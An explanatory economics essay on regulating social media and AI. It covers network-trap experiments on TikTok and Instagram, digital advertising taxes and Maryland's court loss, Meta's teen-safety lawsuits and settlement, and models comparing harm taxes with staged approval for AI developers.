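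| What happens for four weeks | Average TikTok user | Average Instagram user |
|---|---|---|
| The student leaves alone | asks for $55 | asks for $47 |
| The student leaves, and researchers have offered other students money to leave too | asks for $39 | asks for $37 |
| All participating students at the university leave together | would pay $24 | would pay $6 |

The first row shows the usual measure of consumer surplus, which makes both platforms look valuable. The last row has the opposite sign because the average user would give up money to make the platform disappear from campus, including from their own phone. This was true of 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users.

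Bursztyn and colleagues explain the difference with a simple identity:

value of using it, compared with being the only one left out = value of using it, compared with nobody having it + cost of being left out.

For TikTok, this gives $55 = −$24 + $79. Compared with no one at the university using TikTok, the average user is $24 worse off, but would be $79 worse off as the only person without it. Using TikTok is therefore $55 better than being left out, which makes it the sensible choice. For Instagram, the loss from being left out is $53.

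A student's choice to use TikTok shows only that they prefer it to being left out, so economists can't make their usual inference that people are better off with a product they choose. A product can gain users who are all choosing sensibly and still leave the group worse off. Even among students who didn't use the platforms, 83% would pay to have other students leave TikTok and 56% would pay to have them leave Instagram, although the Instagram figure comes from only 25 people.

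A voluntary pledge to quit TikTok could easily fail to get students out of this trap, because each student would like the others to quit but would rather stay. In the table's middle row, the average TikTok user still asks for $39 to leave when other students are leaving.

The results are open to serious doubt. Only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users agreed to take part, and people who love a platform are less likely to sign up for a study about quitting it. The campus-wide departure was also partly hypothetical. The researchers said it would happen only if they recruited two-thirds of a university's students, and they never recruited that many. Participants in the Instagram experiment put the chance of it happening at 45%, which suggests that most took it fairly seriously.

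A bigger worry is that the answers depend on how the question is worded. Only 33% of TikTok users said they would prefer to live in a world without it, although 60% would pay for everyone on campus to leave. For Instagram, 57% preferred a world without it and 46% would pay for everyone to leave. The exact dollar figures therefore aren't very reliable. But when students were asked the same questions about map apps, they valued the apps even if everyone would lose them, and only 5% wanted a world without them. A general dislike of technology companies can't explain that difference.

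If the trap is real, a company can profit by making life worse for people who stay away. TikTok hides comments from people without an account, and X blocks full threads. In a later policy brief, *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) suggest that regulators look first at features like these, and at notifications that play on the fear of missing out. They are more cautious about a Pigouvian tax on use. A person who quits because of the tax makes things a little better for non-users but a little worse for remaining users, who have one fewer friend to talk to. In their sample, a tax high enough to empty the platforms would have left students better off on average, so they think some smaller tax could also help. They don't claim to know the right rate for the general population.

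Rules for a single platform might also just move people to another one. *Measuring Markets for Network Goods* (Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) found that people valued other social apps substantially more if everyone left TikTok, as under the then-proposed American ban, than if they left alone.

Regulators who target design also have to distinguish features people enjoy from features they would switch off if they could decide in advance. Both kinds keep users on the platform longer. Allcott and colleagues call for more research on this distinction. It also matters in court now that a Los Angeles jury has found Meta and Google negligent in how they designed their platforms.

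### Would subscriptions work better?

A company that charges a monthly fee and shows no advertisements earns the same from a subscriber who watches for one hour as from one who watches for three. It still wants people to form a habit, since bored subscribers cancel. Even so, replacing advertising with subscriptions might remove much of the profit from use that people regret.

*Online Business Models, Digital Ads, and User Welfare* (Acemoglu, Huttenlocher and colleagues, 2025) gives a different reason to prefer subscriptions. In the paper's model, a platform mixes entertainment with advertisements, which help users learn how much they would value a product. Some users correctly judge how informative the advertisements are, while others naively overestimate it.

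A small example shows how this can hurt both groups. Four people are thinking of buying headphones that cost $4 to make. Two of them, one careful and one naive, would get $14 of value from the headphones. The other two, also one careful and one naive, would get $10. Without advertising, the seller does best by charging $10, at which price all four buy and the seller makes a $24 profit.

Now advertising convinces the two naive people that the headphones are worth $6 more than they are. The seller's most profitable price rises to $14, at which three people buy and the seller earns $30. One naive buyer pays $14 for something worth $10. The careful buyer who values the headphones at $14 wasn't fooled but still pays $4 more than before, because the naive buyers have pushed up the price. The other careful person no longer buys. Consumer surplus falls from $8 to −$4, and total surplus from $32 to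 $26.

The seller would pay the platform up to $6 for this advertising. If the four users would pay only $5 in total for a subscription, the platform can earn more from advertising. The users then get $5 worth of entertainment for free and lose $12 on the headphones. A 25% tax on advertising revenue would leave the platform with at most $4.50, so it would switch to subscriptions.

Acemoglu and colleagues reach the same conclusion in their full model, where a tax on digital advertising can improve welfare. They also find that competition doesn't solve the problem, because digital advertising weakens competition between sellers and between platforms. The harm is worse when a platform can offer both a paid plan without ads and a free plan with them, because it can then separate naive users from careful ones. Many online services already offer both.

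A model like this shows that advertising can be harmful, but not how harmful it is in practice. That depends largely on how many people are naive and how often an advertisement leads someone to a product they are glad to have found. Subscriptions also exclude people who can't or won't pay, which could eliminate much of the consumer surplus that free platforms provide. The harm in the model comes from buying things, so the model adds to the evidence about regretted time but doesn't confirm it.

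### Taxing digital advertising

Paul Romer, who shared the 2018 Nobel prize in economics, proposed a tax of this kind in *A Tax That Could Fix Big Tech*, a 2019 essay in the New York Times. He wanted to tax revenue from targeted digital advertising, at rates that rise with the company's size. A company could reduce its tax bill by charging users a subscription or by splitting itself up. Romer cared more about changing how these companies make money than about raising revenue.

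The tax would change little unless the rate were high enough to make subscriptions more profitable. If a company earns 20 cents from each hour of use, a 10% tax leaves it with 18 cents, so it still gains from every hour it adds.

Maryland enacted the first digital advertising tax in the United States in 2021. It applies to companies with at least $100 million in annual worldwide revenue and at least $1 million from digital advertising in the state. The rate ranges from 2.5% to 10%, depending on worldwide revenue (Forvis Mazars, *Maryland Tax Court Invalidates Landmark Digital Advertising Tax*, 2026). Maryland expected the tax to raise about $250 million a year for schools (Broadband Breakfast, *Maryland Tax Court Voids Digital Ad Tax*).

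The tax was a weak way to change what platforms do. Maryland has less than 2% of the US population, and no company would redesign a worldwide service to avoid paying 10% of its advertising revenue there. The rate also didn't depend on harm, so a company owed as much tax on an advertisement beside a recipe as on one in an endless video feed. The tax made more sense as a way to give Maryland a share of the proceeds.

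Companies fought the tax from the start. A county court ruled against it in 2022, but the Maryland Supreme Court threw out that decision the next year because the challengers hadn't first used the state's appeals process (VATupdate, *Maryland Supreme Court Vacates Decision Invalidating Gross Receipts Tax*, 2023). Apple, Google and the streaming service Peacock then asked for refunds of what they had paid for 2022. On 14 August 2026 the state's tax court ruled in their favor in *Apple Inc. v. Comptroller of Maryland* and two other cases, and ordered refunds with interest.

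According to PwC's *Maryland Tax Court finds digital advertising tax invalid in three refund cases* (2026), the court found that the tax violates the Internet Tax Freedom Act, a federal law that stops states from singling out online business for taxation. Maryland had no comparable tax on print or billboard advertising. The court also found that the tax violates the US Constitution's commerce and due process clauses. In one of the cases, it found a First Amendment violation as well, because the law exempted broadcast and news media.

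The federal law is a problem for Romer's tax because it forbids states to single out online advertising, and the argument for the tax is that advertising does special harm when it pays for an online feed. A state could tax all advertising equally, but then newspapers and local radio stations would pay for a problem they didn't cause.

Maryland had collected about $535.5 million from its digital ad tax by July 2026 and left it unspent while the lawsuits continued (Avalara, 2026). The state's comptroller, Brooke Lierman, disagreed with the rulings and promised to keep defending the law. Illinois, Utah and Washington had passed similar taxes within the previous year, and officials there are now studying whether their taxes can survive, according to TaxProf Blog's *Maryland Digital Ad Tax Rulings Shift Debate to What Comes Next* (2026).

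The Internet Tax Freedom Act restricts only states and cities, so Congress could still tax digital advertising. Jake Auchincloss, a member of Congress from Massachusetts, has proposed a federal tax on social media companies in the Education Not Endless Scrolling Act. Much of the money would pay for programs that teach people healthier ways to use social media. The companies would still have largely the same reasons to prolong use, unless the tax also pushed them toward subscriptions.

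## Have lawsuits changed what is profitable for social media companies?

State attorneys general and private plaintiffs have begun to win lawsuits against social media companies. In 2026 New Mexico won judgments of more than $900 million against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, and Meta agreed to pay other states up to $18 billion. Claims on this scale were new because a federal law had long protected social media companies from most lawsuits about what appears on their platforms.

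### Getting around Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, stops courts from treating a website as the publisher of what its users post. A person can sue a newspaper for printing a lie about them, but generally can't sue Facebook over the same lie in a user's post. Without some such protection, no company could safely carry billions of unreviewed posts. But the law also means that a company usually pays nothing for harm done by posts that its own software chose to promote.

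The plaintiffs who succeeded sued over the companies' own actions. According to Rossini (2026), in *Meta’s $17 billion teen safety settlement is really a 1% tax*, the states argued that Meta had built features such as endless scrolling, autoplay and notifications to exploit adolescents' weaknesses, and that it had misled the public about harm its own researchers had found. They also accused it of collecting data from children under 13 without their parents' consent.

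Section 230 still limited the claims about design. In a federal case brought by 29 states, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers allowed those claims to proceed only against filters that alter people's appearance, features for restricting time on the apps, and Instagram's multiple-accounts function. Her ruling excluded endless scrolling and the ranking of posts, which do most to keep people on the apps.

The deception claims were harder for Meta to escape, because Section 230 doesn't cover a company's own statements. The states collected more than a hundred such statements, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Defendant’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). In 2018, for example, Meta told the BBC that wanting something to be addictive played no part in how it designed its products. Yet one internal document included the words "some of our users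 are addicted to our products." Meta argued that its denials couldn't be false, because the standard manuals of mental disorders don't list social media addiction. Judge Gonzalez Rogers replied that the denials were general and didn't refer to any diagnosis, so a jury could reasonably take them to mean that Meta hadn't designed its apps to make teenagers use them compulsively.

Lawsuits over deception may not change products, because a company can avoid the next such suit by describing its product more carefully. It could also stop studying the product's harms, since much of the evidence against Meta came from its own research.

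### Verdicts in New Mexico and Los Angeles

New Mexico's case reached a jury first. The judge told jurors to count the people under 18 in the state who used Meta's platforms but wouldn't have if they had been properly informed of the risks. The jury counted 75,000 violations and set the highest penalty the law allowed, $5,000 each, for a total of $375 million. For comparison, Instagram had about 195,000 monthly users aged 13 to 17 in New Mexico in March 2024.

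In May the judge held a second trial, without a jury, on whether Meta had created a public nuisance, meaning a harm to the community as a whole. New Mexico's First Judicial District Court found in its *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), filed on 6 August, that problematic social media use was a cause of a mental health crisis among the state's young people. The judge ordered Meta to change some of its features and to pay for a $567 million fund to reduce the harm. Meta is challenging both the earlier penalty and this order.

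The judgment contains unusually direct evidence that Meta knew how its features affected use. A presentation from May 2020 had an arrow from "Fewer Notifications" to "Fewer Sessions", and another from there to "Less Time Spent". According to a presentation from August 2022, 18.3% of Instagram's weekly teenage users showed behavior associated with problematic use, and 7.4% used the app at hours when they should probably have been asleep.

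In the Los Angeles case, a jury found that Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, had negligently designed their products in ways that contributed to one teenage girl's mental health problems. It set damages of $4.2 million against Meta and $1.8 million against Google. These amounts are trivial for either company, but thousands of people have filed similar claims. If 4,000 of them each won $4.2 million from Meta, it would owe almost $17 billion. However, Meta is appealing, and most of those claims may be weaker than the one lawyers took to trial first.

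Hundreds of school districts have also sued. The companies had chosen which district's case would go to trial first in federal court, but Google, TikTok, Snap and Meta had all settled it by 21 May, according to the Tech Oversight Project (2026), a group that campaigns against large technology companies. The next federal trial of a school district's case, from Tucson, Arizona, was planned for January 2027.

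### What Meta agreed to do

The states' trial against Meta opened in Oakland on 18 August 2026. Eight days later, before Mark Zuckerberg had testified, Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories without admitting wrongdoing. Texas announced a separate settlement of more than $1 billion, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026).

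Meta will pay the larger group at least $12.2 billion over ten years, and up to $17.1 billion if other social media companies agree to similar terms, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office (2026). In that case, the rules for teenagers would also become stricter. The California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) describes both versions of the time limits, and Meta (2026) states how long they last.

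| Default for users under 18 | At first | If rivals adopt similar rules |
|---|---|---|
| Daily time limit | Two hours, across Facebook and Instagram | One hour per app |
| Night block | Midnight to 6 a.m. | 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. |
| How long Meta must keep these limits | Five years | Ten years |

Only a parent can lift the limits. Direct messages are exempt from the time limit and the night block. Meta must also silence most notifications at night and during school hours, hide like counts, and block filters that imitate cosmetic surgery. Teenagers will see a prompt after every 15 minutes of continuous scrolling and can choose a feed that isn't personalized.

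These rules work only if Meta knows who is a teenager. Within a year, it must be able to tell under-13s, teenagers and adults apart with a set level of accuracy. This accuracy matters because Meta earns more when its software mistakes a 15-year-old for an adult.

An outside auditor will check compliance once a year for five years, with access to Meta's staff, documents and raw data. Swift (2026) calls the auditor the settlement's main means of enforcement, and notes that New Mexico couldn't get one through its court order. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) says that Meta must draw up a plan to correct any serious weakness, but doesn't have to follow the auditor's recommendations. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit, told Bansal and Hendrix that the states will apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential. If so, parents would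 have to rely on the states to tell them whether the apps had become safer.

### Is the payment large enough to matter?

Meta's revenue in 2025 was $201 billion (DLN News, 2026). The maximum payment, $17.1 billion over ten years, is about 0.9% of that revenue per year, and the guaranteed part is about 0.6%. The table compares the maximum payment with other amounts.

| Compared with | Amount | $17.1 billion as a share |
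|---|---|---|
| Ten years of revenue at the 2025 level | $2.01 trillion | 0.9% |
| Ten years of revenue at the level expected for 2026 | $2.54 trillion | 0.7% |
| Profit in the second quarter of 2026 | $15.85 billion | 108% |
| New Mexico's award per resident, applied to the 47 states | about $125 billion | 14% |
| Meta's estimate of the highest possible penalty | $1.4 trillion | 1.2% |

The expected revenue for 2026 comes from S&P Global (2026), and the quarterly profit comes from Quartr's *Meta Platforms (META) Q2 2026 earnings summary* (2026). New Mexico won about $440 per resident, while the 47 states will get at most about $60 per resident. Some discount is reasonable, since the 47 states avoided the risk of losing and New Mexico may still lose on appeal.

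The settlement will also cost Meta less than the headline figures. Because Meta pays in instalments, the guaranteed $12.2 billion is worth about $10 billion today, assuming 5% interest. Tax deductions reduce the cost further. American companies generally can't deduct fines, but they can deduct payments that repair harm. According to PPC Land, the states must report that at least half the money they receive is for repairing harm. At the federal tax rate of 21%, deducting half of $17.1 billion would save Meta about $1.8 billion.

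Meta's shares closed about 1% higher on the day of the settlement. Meta had said that the states' suit could lead to penalties of up to $1.4 trillion, enough to wipe out its market value (Fortune, 2026). The rise therefore probably reflects investors' relief that the small risk of such a penalty was gone.

A penalty deters Meta from keeping a feature that makes teenagers scroll for longer if the expected penalty is more than the feature earns from teenagers. The payment could therefore be a deterrent even though it looks small next to Meta's total revenue, most of which comes from adults. Suppose 15 million teenagers in the 47 states bring in $200 each per year, or $3 billion in total, and a fifth of this depends on the disputed features. The features then earn $600 million a year, about half of the guaranteed yearly payment of $1.2 billion. On these numbers, Meta would do better without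 the features if keeping them always cost $1.2 billion a year. Meta doesn't publish its revenue from teenagers, and the true figures could reverse the result.

Meta will also owe the same amount next year whether the average teenager scrolls for one hour or five, so even a larger payment wouldn't make the last hour less profitable, as a tax on each hour of excessive use would. The payment changes Meta's behavior only by showing what future lawsuits might cost.

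That threat remains substantial because the settlement leaves the claims of individuals and school districts in place. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Bansal and Hendrix that Meta was trying to limit the damage from these suits and that it wouldn't work. Lawyers who spoke to The Information for *Meta’s Settlement Ends One Big Battle But the Wider Legal War Looms* also doubted that the deal would help Meta much in its other cases.

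### Do the design changes matter more?

Rossini thinks the redesign matters more than the money, and is probably right. The night block directly removes some of Meta's most doubtful revenue. Millions of teenagers use its platforms between midnight and 4 a.m. in a typical week, and Meta can't show them advertisements while the feed is blocked.

Defaults matter because few people change them. During the trial, the states accused Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, of publicly promoting "Take a Break", a feature that nudged teenagers to close the app, even though few teenagers used it, Ruwitch (2026) reported in *California says states, Meta agree to $17 billion settlement*. The new time limit applies unless a parent acts, but teenagers have to choose the non-personalized feed. Mariana Olaizola Rosenblat of New York University called this a major missed opportunity in an interview for Jackson's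 *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* (2026). Rosenblat would have let users build feeds from topics and people they select, since many dislike feeds in date order.

The rules restrict Meta without changing its incentives. Each minute below the daily limit is as profitable as before, so Meta still has good reason to make the permitted two hours as absorbing as possible, and it can still use endless scrolling. Meta also gains when parents lift the limit, and it designs the screens they use to lift it.

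Meta has one reason of its own to reduce compulsive use. An internal presentation from 2023 found that teenagers who said social media interfered with their lives were 2.1 times as likely to delete Instagram. A company that plans far enough ahead might therefore give up some use now to keep its users longer. Meta knew this three years before the settlement, but it still took a trial to get a time limit that teenagers can't dismiss.

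Competition makes voluntary restraint harder. If Instagram closes at midnight and TikTok doesn't, many teenagers will open TikTok. The settlement addresses this by making $4.9 billion of the payment depend on Meta's rivals. Meta says half of that money depends on YouTube and half on TikTok, and that each must adopt similar limits and pay the states a matching amount. Other accounts of the deal also include Snap. The rivals could be bound by their own settlements, by new laws or by a voluntary agreement to have their compliance verified.

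Meta is thus urging its rivals to do something that would cost Meta another $4.9 billion and impose stricter limits on its own apps. This is partly public relations, but it also suggests that Meta would gain a lot if its competitors faced the same limits. Teenagers might gain too. The college students described earlier often used TikTok and Instagram mainly because others did, and a teenager who is offline at midnight misses less if everyone else is offline too.

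The plan's strictest limits could still fail if a new app becomes popular. Under the settlement, the condition of industry-wide adoption may lapse if a similar app attracts at least 5 million teenagers who spend at least 30 minutes a day on it for four consecutive months. This protects Meta from losing users to an unregulated newcomer.

### The companies' objections

Meta disputes that its products cause the harm. It has argued that social media addiction isn't a recognized disorder, and it told the federal court that the science was at best uncertain. In the New Mexico evidence, persistent sadness or hopelessness among the state's high school students was 16% higher in 2023 than in 2013, and major depressive episodes among young people more than doubled over roughly the same period. This leaves room for doubt about the cause, because other things changed in those years too, and the judgment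 notes that genes, families, neighborhoods and wider social forces all affect mental health. The experiments described earlier found small average effects, though they tested adults.

The court records contain much stronger evidence about whether Meta knew about compulsive use than about how much depression it caused. That evidence may be enough to show deception, but not to calculate a tax equal to the harm, which would require knowing how much of the harm would disappear if Meta changed its products.

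The free speech objection is that a feed is a selection of other people's speech, so a government restricts speech when it dictates how the feed works or when people may read it. Critics whom Jackson cites say the states used a settlement to obtain changes that courts would have struck down if a law had required them, though similar state laws have had mixed results so far. Because Meta agreed to the terms, users who object may have no way to challenge them. Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, considers some of the changes reasonable but worries about the age checks, which will require Meta to collect more data about all its users. Ruane also fears that the duty to keep sexual content from minors could lead to censorship of material on LGBTQ+ identity or reproductive health.

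The penalties are also poorly connected to proven harm. New Mexico's jury counted teenagers who might have stayed off the apps if they had been better informed, whether or not the apps had hurt them. Each one added $5,000 to the penalty, so Meta owed as much for a teenager who lost an hour's sleep as for one who developed an eating disorder. The $1.4 trillion figure is even harder to connect to harm, because at $5,000 each it would represent 280 million violations, many times the number of teenagers in the United States. The states settled while Meta faced that figure, before any court had estimated how much harm the company had done to the teenagers they represented.

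## Can taxes on harm or approval rules steer AI developers?

A government that wants to tax the harm from a new AI model has to estimate that harm before many people have used the model. The states that sued Meta, by contrast, could draw on years of the company's own research about apps that teenagers were already using. Experts disagree about how much harm to expect from AI, so the tax could be far higher or lower depending on whose view the government accepts. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) gives the example of two winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak openly about the threats AI poses to humanity, while Yann LeCun has dismissed such fears as overblown.

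The tax on harm described at the start worked because officials knew how much harm each design did. Economists have studied what happens when officials know less, and in some cases a rule does better than a tax.

### Prices against quantities

In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), the economist Martin Weitzman considered a regulator who doesn't know a company's costs and can set either a price, such as a tax on pollution, or a quantity, such as a limit on it. Weitzman showed that the better choice depends on how steeply the costs and the harm change.

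Suppose an AI company could block 100 kinds of dangerous request for about $1 million each. The harm is grave if it blocks fewer than 50 and slight if it blocks at least 50. A tax of $1 million on each kind left unblocked would be risky. If blocking costs $1.1 million per kind, the company pays the tax and blocks none. If it costs $0.9 million, the company blocks all 100. A rule that requires the company to block 50 comes close to the best outcome at either cost.

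Now suppose that each kind does $1 million of harm no matter how many others the company blocks, and that each block costs more than the one before. The $1 million tax is then exactly right, because the company blocks every kind whose harm exceeds the cost of blocking it. A rule that requires blocking 50 kinds could force the company to spend $5 million to prevent $1 million of harm.

People who worry about catastrophes usually have in mind harms where a little too much freedom does enormous damage. Weitzman's result gives them a reason to prefer limits over taxes. But in his model, the company knows its own costs and the regulator doesn't. With AI, the two may also disagree about how much harm to expect.

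### When the company is more optimistic than the regulator

Guerreiro and colleagues model that dispute. One developer has designed an AI model and can sell it over two periods. Each user benefits but also slightly harms every household, including those that don't use the model, so total harm grows with the number of users. The developer can sell to everyone at once or start with a limited group, which may reveal how harmful the model is. The developer expects less harm than society does, and neither side treats the other's opinion as evidence.

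Let v be the most a user would pay, after allowing for any harm to that user. Let d be the harm the developer expects each user to do to each household, and let s be the harm society expects. There are N households, and k is 1 if the developer suffers the harm as one household would, or 0 if it suffers none.

The developer sells to everyone when v ≥ k × d.

Society gains from this when v ≥ (N + k) × s.

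With 100 million households, the developer ignores nearly all the harm even if it agrees with society about the risk. Its optimism widens the gap. If the relevant condition fails in the first period, a limited trial may still be worthwhile for what it could reveal.

To compare policies, consider an example in which each user would pay $100 per period for an AI model. A dangerous model does $300 of harm per user, counting all households together, and a safe one does none. The regulator thinks the model is as likely to be dangerous as safe, so it expects $150 of harm per user. The developer puts the chance of danger at one in six, so it expects $50. Because the developer suffers none of the harm, without regulation it sells to everyone and keeps selling even if the model proves dangerous.

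The government could first tax harm after it happens. The developer expects to pay $50 per user and keep the other $50, so it still sells to everyone at once, although the regulator expects society to lose $50 on each user. This tax would work perfectly if the developer and the regulator agreed about the risk. Charging triple the harm would stop this developer from selling to everyone at once, but it would make a developer that shared the regulator's view far too cautious. The regulator can't tell which kind of developer it faces.

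A tax on expected harm avoids part of this problem, because the regulator charges its own estimate of the harm, $150 per user, in advance. The developer would lose $50 on each sale, so it would no longer sell to everyone. It may still run a trial, since the tax will fall to zero if the trial shows the model is safe. But the developer is too confident that the result will be good, so it makes the trial too large.

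Suppose that the chance of a trial revealing the truth is the square root of the share of households in it, so a trial on 25% of households has a 50% chance. If it reveals nothing, the expected harm remains too high to sell the model. Let x be the share of households in the trial. Over the two periods, the expected gains per household are:

regulator's estimate = −$50x + $50√x

developer's estimate = −$50x + $83√x

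The first term is the loss on each trial user. The second is the gain from selling a safe model to everyone later. The regulator puts the chance of that gain at one in two, and the developer puts it at five in six. The regulator's formula is highest at 25% of households and the developer's at 69%.

In principle, a more complicated tax could correct for the developer's optimism. But the regulator would have to know what the developer believes, and if asked, the developer would pretend to be pessimistic to lower its tax bill.

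Guerreiro and colleagues therefore recommend approval in two stages. The regulator first either allows full release or limits the developer to a trial of a set size. It then uses the trial results to decide whether to approve the model or order its withdrawal. The developer in the example would like a larger trial, so it uses the full 25% allowed, and the regulator doesn't need to find out what the developer believes.

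| Policy | Households using the model at first | If it proves dangerous | Expected net benefit per household |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | Developer keeps selling | −$100 |
| Tax on realized harm | 100% | Developer withdraws it | $0 |
| Tax on expected harm | 69% | Developer withdraws it | $7 |
| Two-stage approval | 25% | Regulator withdraws it | $12.50 |

The last column uses the regulator's odds and adds up both periods. Guerreiro and colleagues note that a tax could have the same effect as the approval rule if it confiscated the revenue of any developer that sold more or less than the right number.

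### Why the recommendation changed

The same economists preferred a different policy three years earlier. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) concluded that approval alone wasn't enough. They preferred to require testing and make developers liable for harm, which came close to the best outcome even when a company couldn't pay for all the harm it did. This combination also had the advantage of letting developers release products without permission. In a September 2024 revision, they favored testing with approval, but thought it would still fall short of the best outcome. The claim that two-stage approval reaches the best outcome first appeared in 2025 and remains in the 2026 version.

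Part of the change comes from the disagreement about risk, which the 2023 version left out. But the later versions also dropped the developer's choice of how novel to make its model. In the 2023 version, more novel models were riskier. An approval rule can keep a bad model off the market, but it doesn't give the company the right incentives when it decides what to build. The 2026 version leaves out this weakness because it starts with a finished model, but the weakness still exists in practice and is a good argument for combining approval with liability.

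### What if the regulator is wrong?

Two-stage approval reaches the outcome that the regulator considers best. Under a tax on realized harm, the developer instead sells to everyone at once. In the example, approval is worth $12.50 more per household over the two periods than the tax if the regulator's odds are correct. If the developer's odds are correct, approval is worth $79 less, at $54 compared with $133 under the tax.

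Those figures depend on the numbers chosen, but any approval rule replaces the company's judgment with the regulator's, which helps only when the regulator's is better. Guerreiro and colleagues accept that charging developers for realized harm works well when they know much more than regulators and the two mostly agree. But developers' estimates deserve some suspicion because developers profit from optimism. Insurers don't have that bias, and Guerreiro and colleagues point out that major insurers have tried to exclude AI from corporate policies. This shows that outsiders find the risk hard to price, but it doesn't show that the risk is high.

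A company also has to be able to withdraw its model. Guerreiro and colleagues treat permanent release as a special case in which there is no second period to use what was learned in the first, so the regulator should simply allow models whose expected benefits exceed their expected harm. This matters for open-weight models, because a company can't recall the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, once people have downloaded them. But the special case is too pessimistic, because the company could first run a trial on its own servers, where it can still switch the model off.

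Small trials may miss harms that appear only when nearly everyone uses a product. In the TikTok experiment, the average student wanted money to quit alone but would have paid for everyone on campus to quit. A trial that gave TikTok to a few students at each university might have found little harm. In the model of Guerreiro and colleagues, each user does the same harm however many users there are, so a regulator can safely extrapolate from a small trial.

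The case for approval rules is stronger when users harm themselves by using a product and don't notice. Users who know that a product will do them $40 of harm will pay $40 less for it, which gives the developer a reason to fix the problem. If they don't notice the harm, the developer can still charge the full price. A regulator that has to approve a model can count this harm as well as the harm to other people.

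Limited trials are at least practical. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened a regulatory sandbox in 2015, where companies test financial products on a limited number of customers under supervision, and more than 50 regulators have since adopted the idea. AI companies sometimes restrict releases voluntarily. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, a restricted release of its Claude Mythos model intended to reveal risks before wider use. Guerreiro and colleagues say that when they first presented their work, people often found such restraint implausible. Project Glasswing shows that a developer may choose to run a trial, but if the developer also sets the trial's size and decides what counts as a good result, its choices may still be bad for everyone else.

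### Is it better to wait or to learn by using AI?

Regulators also have to decide how fast the economy should adopt AI. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, argue for adopting it gradually while society learns about the risks. They find that if the possible damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, faster productivity growth calls for slower adoption. A model that can do twice as much useful work could also do twice as much damage, and an economy that has come to depend on it may be unable to stop using it.

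Companies that don't pay for all the damage their AI causes will adopt it at the wrong speed. According to *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, regulating all sectors alike would help but generally wouldn't be enough. Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI* describes the suggested remedy as a tax on machine learning plus limits on its use in particular sectors. That combination seems sensible because a mistake by the same model could do little harm in holiday planning but shut down a power station.

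The case for waiting assumes that regulators will discover the dangers with time alone. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and argues that regulators often learn about harm only when people use a technology, in which case they learn nothing by waiting. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, similarly says that the only way to address AI's risks properly is "to ship product and learn."

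Gans's model also has two periods. Let b be the benefit of AI in each period, h the harm if it turns out to be harmful, and p the chance that it will. If later benefits count as much as present ones, and society can abandon AI after discovering harm, full adoption is worthwhile when

(b − p × h) + (1 − p) × b > 0.

The first part is the expected result now, and the second is the benefit of continuing if AI proves harmless. With the earlier figures of $100 and $300, a regulator that couldn't learn from adoption would approve AI only if the chance of harm was below one in three. If it can learn, the limit rises to one in two. A regulator that puts the chance at 40% expects to lose $20 per user at first and gain $60 later, so it should approve AI.

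Adoption that society can't reverse calls for more caution. In Gans's model, if the chance of harm is 35%, the best initial level of adoption is 100% when adoption is reversible, but only about 46% when it isn't.

Regulators learn from users in both Gans's model and the model by Guerreiro and colleagues, but the two lead to very different recommendations for the initial release. In Gans's reversible case, each extra user adds equally to the chance of spotting harm, so the best policy is all or nothing. In the other model, the first users teach the most, which makes a small trial attractive. Much of the argument about how fast to release AI is therefore about how much a regulator can learn from the first few thousand users.

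The answer probably depends on the harm. A laboratory can test whether a model gives useful help to someone building a weapon before the model is released, but it can't test what ten years of AI-written homework would do to a school system. Gans is mainly concerned with harms like misinformation and job losses, which resemble those of earlier technologies. Learning by doing is much worse advice for a danger that could kill millions of people the first time it appeared.

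Gans also warns that the prospect of regulation can discourage useful work, citing a 35% fall in patents on implants after it became possible that product liability would be extended. Delay is also a drawback in the economic models, because a safe AI model provides no benefit while it is off the market.

### Can competition make regulators less informed?

Guerreiro and colleagues' paper assumes a single developer, but real regulators face several competing developers that know more than the regulators do. The paper's 2024 revision summarizes work by Steven Callander and Hongyi Li, who found that more competition can make it harder for regulators to get reliable information.

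An established company earns money from existing products, so it wants approval for a new technology only if this would improve on what it already has. The regulator also wants improvements on the present situation, so it has some reason to trust the company's advice. A newcomer has no existing earnings to lose and will ask for approval whenever it expects to profit. As competition grows, regulators learn less from what companies tell them and become less likely to approve beneficial innovations.

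This is a problem for anyone who wants both more competition and better safety regulation, but it is a weak reason to protect a dominant company. Meta was well established when it denied designing its products to be addictive, and its internal research became useful to the public largely because the states sued. Required trials are a better solution if someone other than the developer can check the results, because a regulator can then rely less on what companies choose to disclose.

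### Paying companies to do safety work

A government can reward safety instead of charging for harm. In *Racing to Safety*, Eyal-Cohen and Arbel (2026) say that AI companies put tens or even hundreds of dollars into building more powerful systems for every dollar they put into safety. They argue that the US government sees ordinary regulation as a handicap in a race with China, but that a tax credit could make safety research profitable without making other research unprofitable.

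Narotzki, a tax scholar at the University of Akron, describes an earlier draft of the plan. Companies would get tax breaks for safety research, and customers would get credits for buying AI systems that met recognized safety standards. Companies whose systems caused serious failures would pay penalties and repay their earlier tax breaks, and the money would fund independent safety research. The tax break for research is modeled on an American tax credit for developing drugs for rare diseases, which few companies would otherwise find profitable.

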